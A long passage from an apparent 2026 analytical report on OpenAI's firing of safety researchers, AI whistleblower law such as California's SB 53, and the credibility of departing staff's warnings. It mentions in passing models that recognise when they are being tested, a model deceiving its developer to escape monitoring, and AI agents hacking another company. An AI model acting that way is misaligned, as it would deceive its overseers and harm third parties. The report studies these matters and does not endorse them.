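OpenAI's explanation is plausible too. Model designs are among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff nearly the same access as an employee, it still told its employees not to share model architectures with METR. If one of the three described Astra's design to an outsider without permission, many companies would have dismissed that person. An investigator would also have fair reason to be concerned about disappearing messages between an employee and a suspected leaker, because nobody can check what the two wrote.

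Deleted messages don't show that anyone leaked a secret, and deleting them may have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the researchers. Korbak called the setting that deletes messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI has not publicly claimed that it found a message containing a secret.

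Both explanations could be true. It is hard to argue against a model design without revealing something about it. An employee who wants competing companies to renounce opaque designs has to talk to outsiders about the subject his employer guards most closely. He and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about whether such a conversation was safety work or mishandling of sensitive information.

It is also possible that OpenAI found a real but minor breach, such as the use of an unapproved app, and would have overlooked it in a less troublesome employee. The company says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The best test would be how it treated employees who had done the same thing but had not criticized the company. Its investigators questioned other people, but neither what they found on those people's phones nor what happened to those people afterwards is public.

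There is little public evidence that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for their posts, but speaking to outside researchers was very likely part of the reason in Korbak's and Balesni's cases. OpenAI's own remark about Signal supports their accounts. It remains unknown whether they revealed anything serious enough to justify dismissal. In Wang's case, there is too little evidence to favour either explanation.

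### Why colleagues cannot tell what is safe to say

Employers often have good reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal. Former employees have some claim to privacy and may sue over what the company says about them, and a full account of a leak can reveal the secret again. OpenAI may also have learned to say less after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Thezvi pointed out that Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act he was fired for, and that this detail made OpenAI look worse.

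This silence hurts the people who still work there, because they can't tell what might get them dismissed. An OpenAI researcher might want METR's opinion on a worrying test result. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for revealing a model design, she can safely ask METR as long as she leaves designs out. If it dismissed him for using Signal, she can ask on Slack. If the reason was that he talked to METR too often, she should probably not ask at all. If it was that he complained too much about monitorability, even raising the result with her manager could put her job at risk.

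OpenAI's denial does not much help an employee deciding whether to raise a concern. Understanding AI observed that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so she would expect the same denial either way. The cautious choice for her is to avoid everything that might have caused the dismissals, including conduct that OpenAI approves of. Even a company that had dismissed three people purely for leaking would therefore lose warnings it wanted to hear.

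Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three researchers. Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, who had both left OpenAI earlier, also reacted publicly. Mishkin warned that the dismissals would have a chilling effect on dissent, and Sastry accused the company of repeatedly giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade.

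This evidence is weak, however. The accounts from inside OpenAI are second-hand and come from people in a dispute with the company, and Mishkin and Sastry no longer work there. In October thezvi noted that current staff had not commented. Fear would explain that silence, but so would legal advice or private knowledge that the company was right. A drop in the number of concerns staff raise, or in their contacts with outside evaluators, would be better evidence, but OpenAI has not published figures on either.

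### Inquiries and policy since October

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, accused OpenAI of apparently firing whistleblowers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

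The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This exchange suggests that managers could treat a safety warning as an obstacle to a release, but it does not show why OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

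The three do not appear to have sued either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the researchers probably had no whistleblower protection if they had shared information only with private safety organisations. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgment until more facts emerged.

A court may still examine how OpenAI treats its critics. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over its AI agents' attacks and blamed an internal culture that put growth and speed above safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reported that the state also accuses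 OpenAI in its complaint of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru is a weak source, and The Vanguard USA's account does not include this accusation. If the complaint includes it, the state could seek internal documents about the dismissals.

The researchers had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The agreements let evaluators talk to the researchers and engineers whose work they assess, so some conversations like those Korbak had with METR now have explicit approval. OpenAI does not appear to have published the general rules on outside contact that the three dismissed researchers asked for, so an employee who wants advice from any other organisation still has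 to guess whether asking is allowed.

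## What does the law protect, and have employees helped to change it?

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had posted warnings online and talked to outside safety organisations. US whistleblower laws rarely protect disclosures to the public or to such organisations, and they cover only certain workers and subjects. An employee who falls outside any of these limits usually has no claim, even if the warning is true.

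### Who can report what, and to whom

| Law | Who can use it | Recipients | Subject | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with power to correct the problem | Violations of law | Damages; a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 (Labor Code, section 1107.1) | "Covered employees" of frontier developers | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to correct the problem | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Court orders, legal fees |
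| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Supervisors, public bodies | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Managers, directors, government agencies | Much the same as in New York | Reinstatement, back pay, limited damages |
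| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Company channels, public authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Set by each member state |
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible violations of securities law | SEC penalties against the company |
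| US National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Colleagues, the labour board, sometimes the public | Pay and working conditions, raised jointly | Reinstatement, back pay |

California's laws matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. The state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry, but only when they report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53, the frontier AI transparency act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, extends that protection in two ways.

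California's SB 53 creates new legal duties, which gives employees more violations to report. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee, whatever their job, can report a breach of these duties under the state's general whistleblower law.

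SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken. This protection applies only to a covered employee, defined in section 1107 (text on FindLaw) as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to harm, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

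It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that on a broad reading it includes everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. On a narrow reading it includes only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide, so employees may have to report without knowing whether they are protected.

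The danger must also be very large. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

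Reporter Jason Winshell wrote in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects only reports of harm that has already happened. That seems to confuse two parts of the statute. Most critical safety incidents require actual harm, but in the whistleblower section they only help define which employees are covered. A covered employee may report a danger even if nobody has been hurt.

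The law's procedural remedies are stronger than its financial ones. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, allows a court to order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and allows an employee who wins to recover legal fees. The section does not mention compensatory or punitive damages, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicted more litigation over what relief is available. The Institute for Law & AI expects employees to be able to claim damages, probably because SB 53 leaves the remedies of other laws in place. The institute calls the state's penalty of $10,000 per violation meagre for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

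Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Any employee acting in good faith can use the channel, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" the danger exists. Someone whose name leaks after they report a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53.

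### When the public is a lawful audience

Of the laws in the table, the EU Whistleblower Directive is the main one that sets out when a worker may go public. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker can report to the company or directly to an authority, and needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

Article 15 of the Directive protects workers who disclose publicly in two situations. In the first, the worker has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, which is normally three months but can be six in justified cases. In the second, the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that going to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. The company must then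 prove that any later mistreatment had a different cause. The Directive works through national laws and protects people whose work those laws cover, so an engineer in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

In American securities law, Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies, and a 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements was based on it. The rule could help an employee who believes that a company misled investors about its safety testing, but it does not cover a danger that the company has described honestly.

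The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It can cover a public appeal if the appeal concerns their own employment and is not maliciously false. Two researchers who jointly complain that their team is too small for its workload have a reasonable claim to protection. Their claim is much weaker if they warn only that a model endangers the public, because the labour board has sometimes denied protection when workers' complaints were about the welfare of customers or patients.

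### Laws elsewhere in the United States

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps, but it had not become law by August 2026. According to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate sent it to a committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action by June 2026. In July 2026, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues were still proposing amendments to the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, included only one enacted law, on a different subject.

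The bill would protect people who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. It covers reports of security lapses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company broke no law.

New York's legislature included protections for employees and contractors in its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a renegotiated version in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. San Francisco Public Press reported that the state will instead rely on its existing whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this existing law covers a risk of significant harm to even a single person, which makes it broader than SB 53 in that respect. Illinois widened its general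 whistleblower law in January 2025 to include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### Three invented cases

Suppose an engineer on a product team in San Francisco posts on X that her company's next model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company fires her. She would probably lose a claim under either of California's whistleblower laws, even if she was right about the model. Neither law lists the public among the recipients of protected disclosures, and the Institute for Law & AI observes that SB 53 makes no explicit exception for imminent danger.

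Her better arguments come from laws on political activity and labour rather than whistleblowing. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might help if her post urged people to support a bill. Federal labour law might help if she and her colleagues were also protesting about their working conditions. If she worked in Paris, she could rely on the Directive after reporting to an authority and waiting for it to act, or immediately if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. She would also need reasonable grounds to think the release breached the AI Act.

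A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large California developer has a much stronger case. The company's safety framework requires a biological weapons test before every release, but managers skip it, and he calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. He is very likely a covered employee, and he is also reporting a violation of law, which any employee may do. The attorney general's office must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

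Three weeks later his manager moves him to another project. In court, the researcher must show that his report more likely than not contributed to the move. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have moved him anyway. This burden matters because an employer can often point to some other reason, as with the dismissals at Google and OpenAI. The judge can also order a temporary remedy before the trial, and must consider whether refusing one would discourage the researcher's colleagues from reporting. But the order cannot prevent the company from disciplining him for something unrelated.

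A third employee, also in California, tells an outside evaluator that the company left alarming results out of a system card. Neither California law protects that conversation, because the evaluator is not a government agency or her manager. The law would have protected her if she had told the attorney general the same facts, because omitting the results may have made the company's public statements misleading. If the company had authorised her to discuss the results with the evaluator, she would not have broken any confidentiality rule, but the company could still have dismissed her if she was employed at will.

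The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 also leaves companies that evaluate models unprotected from retaliation if they report a problem or help a government investigation. A developer that learned of such a report could stop hiring the evaluator. Gitau and colleagues warn that the federal bill could leave contracted evaluators unprotected too.

### Danger that breaks no law

Suppose the company in the second case runs the biological weapons test and the model fails it. Managers then loosen the framework, publish the change with a justification and release the model. The researcher may think this reckless, but SB 53 lets a company revise its framework, so he may have no violation to report. His protection would then depend on whether he is a covered employee and can show reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the definition of catastrophic risk. A colleague on the sales team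 who saw the same results would probably have no protection.

This gap exists because American whistleblower laws developed around industries with many safety rules. The groups that sponsored SB 53 made this argument in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*. They wrote that a safety hazard in an established industry probably violates some existing rule, so reporting it is already protected. They described AI as nearly unregulated, so dangerous behaviour might not be illegal.

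SB 53 narrows the gap by making a company's previously voluntary framework enforceable, so an employee can now report a broken promise as a violation of law. How much this helps depends on how specific the framework is. Staff can report that a company skipped a named test it had promised to run before release, but they will find it much harder to identify a violation of a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations".

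Several serious dangers also fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate events, each too small to count on its own. Even a large cyberattack by a model may not count if a human directed it. Researchers must also estimate the harm from a new technology before they know whether their report qualifies, and the institute fears this will put people off reporting.

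The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach that staff may report. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, can protect a worker who reports a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. It also allows some disclosures to the press, under strict conditions.

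Employees may be allowed to report a danger even when the company has broken no law, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about employee reports every year from January 2027, which should at least show whether people use the channel.

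### The staff letter for SB 1047

California's legislature had tried to pass a stronger law the year before. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for severe harms, take precautions and hire outside auditors. It would also have protected employees and contractors who reported noncompliance to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner.

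In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned of biological weapons and cyberattacks, and argued that companies could reasonably test for such harms and guard against them. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and imposed strict standards on them even for basic uses, but he did not criticise its whistleblower provisions.

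The letter's signers therefore didn't get what they asked for. Nor can the letter explain why SB 1047 included whistleblower protection, which was in the bill before the letter appeared. Separately, in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google asked for stronger whistleblower protections, as Lee and Hussain (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, said in August that SB 1047's protections were among his reasons for supporting the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

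After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. They observed that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy might be dangerous without being illegal, and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a wider range of conduct. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

### What staff contributed to SB 53

Legislative records show little direct involvement by AI company staff in SB 53. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in April 2025, all 16 listed supporters were organisations, and the committee had received no opposition by its deadline. The September list included the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, so at least one former employee supported the bill through an organisation. Anthropic supported the bill as a company.

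No one at the committee hearing on 11 September 2025 spoke as an employee of a frontier AI company about working there, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The supporting witnesses came from two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action. The other speakers from outside the legislature, including a lobbyist for Anthropic, gave the positions of organisations. The committee allowed only two witnesses on each side, with two minutes each, so the hearing provides little evidence about whether staff had advised lawmakers privately.

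Staff may have had more influence on the arguments for the bill. The sponsors' April letter argued that broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements could stop researchers from taking a safety concern to the government. Former OpenAI employees had publicly made the same complaint in 2024, and outsiders would probably not have known about such agreements without them. However, the sponsors did not cite any employee, and Wiener had included whistleblower protection in his earlier bill. He and the advocacy groups would probably have proposed it again without further help from staff.

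### How industry narrowed the protections

The bill protected many more people until shortly before it passed. In July 2025 it covered every employee of a large developer. An analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that it also barred developers from using contracts to silence outside organisations that assessed catastrophic risks, or their staff. Amendments of 5 September removed these outside organisations and contractors, and gave only covered employees the special protection for reporting catastrophic risk.

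The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still objected that the bill rewrote the state's whistleblower law for a single industry, and that existing laws already protected people who reported AI safety problems. They also called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" inherently subjective. They wrote that researchers experimenting with new technology may disagree about what is risky, so the law should set a clear line.

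The last objection has some merit, since the Institute for Law & AI also thinks the threshold is too uncertain, though its concern is that employees will stay silent. The trade groups worried that companies wouldn't know what they might be accused of. Their claim that existing laws were enough is much weaker. They cited a California law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects employees who report fraud and securities violations. Neither clearly covers a researcher who believes that a lawful model release could kill people outside the company.

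Sunny Gandhi of Encode told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. Gandhi accepted part of this argument, saying that if too many people had the protections, more might use them unfairly.

The public record doesn't show who asked for each change. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and the Senate Rules Committee did not release his office's communications with outside groups. But the September committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The records contain no comparable statement that a change was made because of AI company staff.

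Not every amendment favoured the companies. Early versions required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law requires more than 50. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, had asked for a lower threshold and for protection for people who go public when other channels fail. The legislature did not add that protection. The final bill passed the Senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

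### Testimony in Washington

Former employees had a more visible role in Congress. On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, testified before a Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Saunders described OpenAI's exit agreements and said that departing staff also had to keep the agreements secret.

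Senator Josh Hawley, who co-led the hearing, became one of the original sponsors of the federal whistleblower bill eight months later. Senator Chuck Grassley's office justified the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the SB 53 records, because a named witness described the problem to a future sponsor, and Grassley, the bill's author, gave that problem as his reason. Congress has not yet enacted the bill.

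## Are public warnings from departing staff believed?

Whistleblower law rarely protects employees who take a warning straight to the public. They depend on being believed, usually without documents to show. Listeners may accept that an employee is sincere and has described real events, but still think the employee's prediction is wrong.

### What Jacob Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI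 had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but thought they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Mint reported that he called for companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to stop improving their models for a time.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mint later reported more than 125 million views. X counts repeat views, so the number of people was probably smaller, and many will have scrolled past without reading. Still, few other statements by AI company employees have spread as far.

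Coxon made several kinds of claims in the posts and in later interviews and testimony, some much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models recognise when someone is testing them | Observation from his work | Developers have reported the same behaviour in system cards |
| OpenAI's agents hacked another company "entirely of their own accord" | Public event | OpenAI confirmed the break-in, but it had given the agents a hacking test and reduced their usual refusals |
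| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of colleagues' opinions | A senior Anthropic researcher agreed in public, but gave a longer period |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors |
| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast | No observation can yet settle it |

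The senior researcher was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, though his period runs to 2036 and Coxon's ended around 2030. Hubinger added that current models were not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. His reply is the best evidence for anything in Coxon's posts, because it came from a named expert who still worked at the company. It confirms that some of the people building AI have this fear, but not that the fear is justified.

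Coxon weakened his own accusation of irresponsibility the day after he posted it. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This makes him look more honest, since someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would probably not have volunteered it. But it also means he was predicting where competition would lead, not reporting a breach he had witnessed.

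### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, which means he left two months before he would have owned any. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Nobody has published the size of his grant, but even a modest one could have been worth a great deal, since investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public that November.

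However, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. On 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford University whether this undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" and that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground, but said, "I like money, bro". He also said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A few days later, after widespread ridicule, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name, according to AFP's report in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

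Coxon's OpenAI shares are a weaker reason to doubt him than the people who ridiculed him suggested. He wants governments to slow AI companies down, which would probably reduce the value of his stake, so in that respect he was arguing against his own interest even before his pledge. The shares would give him a motive to exaggerate only if frightening people about AI makes AI companies more valuable, which is a separate question. His pledge is weaker evidence of sincerity than the Anthropic shares he had already lost, because he made it under pressure and had not yet carried it out when AFP reported it.

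Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which studied how to prevent misuse of the company's models. He resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not mention any decision, model or test. He also said he hoped to study poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, but that he had not been its head of safety or in charge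 of its wider safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI the same week after two years there. She explained why in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026). OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig pointed out that users tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, and argued that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She didn't consider advertising immoral in itself, and she expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published principles, which included labelling them and keeping them separate from the model's answers. But she feared that the income would give OpenAI a growing incentive to override those rules. She proposed alternatives, including charging business customers to fund free access, and outside oversight with real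 power over the use of personal data.

Hitzig's warning was much easier to check than Sharma's, because anyone could see the advertisements and compare later versions with OpenAI's principles. Only Hitzig made a specific request of the company. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements and does not appear to have adopted her alternatives. It didn't need to dispute her facts, since the disagreement was about what it would do in the future and how much revenue was worth the risk.

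Sharma made no request that Anthropic could grant or refuse. His letter still received worldwide coverage, often as a warning about AI, although he had written about the state of the world in general. Readers who already distrusted AI companies and readers who thought he was simply tired of the job could both fill in the missing details to fit their view.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

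Companies that sell AI have often warned that it could threaten humanity. Sceptics suspect that these warnings make the products seem all-powerful, and some are also suspicious of warnings from staff. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of utopia both exaggerate what the technology can do and distract from the harm it already causes. Hanna is a former Google employee who publicly criticised the company when she left, so insiders disagree about which dangers deserve attention.

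Some of Coxon's statements could also serve as advertising. His prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and transform any field overnight is a claim about capability as much as about danger. Anthropic still completed a record stock market debut ten weeks after his warnings, though its shares fell on the first day, leaving the company valued at $1.3 trillion at the close. The warnings may have reassured investors that the product was powerful, or investors may have ignored them.

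Coxon expected to be accused of marketing and wrote that his fears were "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tend to soften their language in the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but he forfeited shares, which fits his account better than it fits a publicity campaign for Anthropic. Hubinger's admission is also hard to explain as promotion, because a company selling a product would not normally want a senior scientist to announce that it has no plan for controlling later versions.

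These replies concern motive, so a sincere warning could still be good publicity by accident. Even this weaker charge fits only some resignations. Hitzig accused OpenAI of preparing to exploit its users' confidences, which would make few people want to use ChatGPT. Sharma made no claims about what Anthropic's models could do.

A 1966 experiment helps to explain why people argue so much about where a speaker's interest lies. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave participants statements attributed to a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, against his apparent interest, than when he argued for giving them less. A researcher who gives up shares to criticise an AI company should benefit in the same way. But if listeners think that fear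 raises the company's value, the criticism seems to serve the researcher's interest and the advantage disappears. The experiment did not involve AI or whistleblowers, so it only suggests how people may judge Coxon.

### What insiders know, and which of them leave

A pretraining researcher sees how quickly models improve and hears what colleagues say in private. Coxon told WIRED that people at Anthropic described the next year or two as the "endgame" and "crunch time", according to IBTimes Australia. An outsider could not easily have learned this. But a researcher can't learn from training models whether a government will intervene, or whether researchers will find a way to control a superintelligence that nobody has built. On those questions, an insider is better informed than most people but has no decisive advantage over a well-informed outsider.

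Public warnings also have a selection problem, because people who think the work is reasonably safe have little reason to resign, and those who do leave seldom write open letters saying it is safe. The public therefore hears mostly from the most worried. Surveys can partly correct for this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, so the survey also has a selection problem.

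Hubinger's estimate is fairly ordinary compared with the survey's results. Coxon's belief that humanity will more likely than not lose control is further from the middle, so it is not a good guide to what AI researchers in general think. Selection also works in the other direction, because people who consider the enterprise reckless are unlikely to join an AI company, and those who stay usually hold shares and have reasons to believe their work is worthwhile. The silence of employees who remain is therefore not good evidence that they disagree with Coxon.

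Forecasts would be hard to assess even with better access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate, and no accepted theory from which to derive one. If they are right, Coxon's "more likely than not" is a personal judgement, and so is a sceptic's near-zero figure. The danger may still be large, but without a reliable number, an employee can contribute more by reporting something definite, such as a skipped test, than by stating a probability.

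People can check some of Coxon's predictions sooner. In November he accused Anthropic of planning to start recursive self-improvement as early as 2027, and told AFP that this could produce highly dangerous systems by the end of that year. If Anthropic does not do this, people should trust his account of its plans less. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not count against him, because he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

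### How colleagues, executives and politicians responded

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon soon after he posted. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI needed to slow down.

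The Associated Press noted this order of events in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026) but did not say that Coxon had caused it. The executives also had to answer for the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Coxon doubted their sincerity, saying at Stanford that the companies gave "lip service" to slowing down so that employees would not leave in large numbers. If he is right, executives take their employees' fears seriously as a staffing risk, whether or not they share them.

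Other powerful people rejected the warnings outright, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Donald Trump, who called fears about AI a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Both had a stake in AI, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and Trump's administration wants to win the AI race. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been calling for AI regulation, so Coxon's warning probably did more to support his view than to change it.

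Some members of the public objected to Coxon's conduct without disputing his claims. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, in The Indian Express, quotes an X user who complained that Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". The complaint was unfair, because Coxon had proposed coordination and a possible pause, but few people who saw the first post would have read that far.

### What polls reveal about trust

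Americans were worried about AI companies in the weeks after the resignation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 73 percent feared the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). KSAT's *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) reported that another 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow.

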